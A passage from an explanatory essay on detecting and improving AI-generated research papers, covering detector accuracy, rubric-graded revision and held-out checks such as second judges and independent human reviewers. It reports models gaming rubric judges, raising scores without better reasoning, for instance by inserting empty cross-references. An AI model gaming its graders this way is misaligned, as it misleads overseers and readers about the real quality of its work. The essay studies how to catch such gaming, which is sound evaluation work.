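Oh and colleagues paired 390 AI-generated papers with human-written ones on similar problems. Their measures picked out the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for Binoculars, a detector based on word probabilities, and at most 68.5% for AI reviewers that read the full text. The human papers had all been accepted at leading venues, so the test partly compares strong papers with weaker ones. This matters less if the aim is to measure quality, and papers with more of the measured faults tended to get lower ratings from ICLR's reviewers.

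These measures are as easy to exploit as a rubric. When Oh and colleagues told a model about the faults and had it revise papers, the scores improved but the reasoning did not. This could happen if, for example, the model added "see Section 3" throughout a paper, which would fix the cross-references without explaining anything.

Their alternative finds each fault, proposes a local edit and checks it against the original manuscript, the code and the experiment outputs. It runs for up to three rounds and keeps only the edits that those records support. This closed 63% of the gap to human papers left by the best ordinary revision method. That figure is based on the same six measures, so human readers would still need to confirm that the papers had improved. But the principle is sound and would suit reconstruction, where an agent could revise a draft to cover more elements while a separate check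 rejected any addition that the agent's materials didn't support.

### What held-out checks can detect

Regrading texts with a different judge but the same rubric reveals those that exploit the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, grading the same texts with the training judge and a stronger model. The stronger model comes from another family because judges can favour models from their own. The method also leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the criteria vary between steps. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

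Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They measured how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it gave with the rubric in its prompt. The resemblance usually stopped growing within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores. A developer could use this sign to decide when to stop training, but not to identify what had gone wrong.

A held-out rubric can sometimes reveal what the original rubric omits, as Meta's second set did after the first round of training, whereas adding a second judge with the original rubric can't. The held-out rubric works best if other people write it from different source papers, because two rubrics from the same prompt are likely to have the same gaps.

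Fresh human readers can find faults that nobody thought to list in the rubric. Goel and colleagues' experts noticed that feasibility had declined, which they could do whether or not any of the ten rubric items for a research goal mentioned it. Specialists who took no part in the training should review the papers of a system trained on reconstruction rubrics. They should compare these papers with the originals and with those of the best untrained system, and say what is wrong before they see the rubric.
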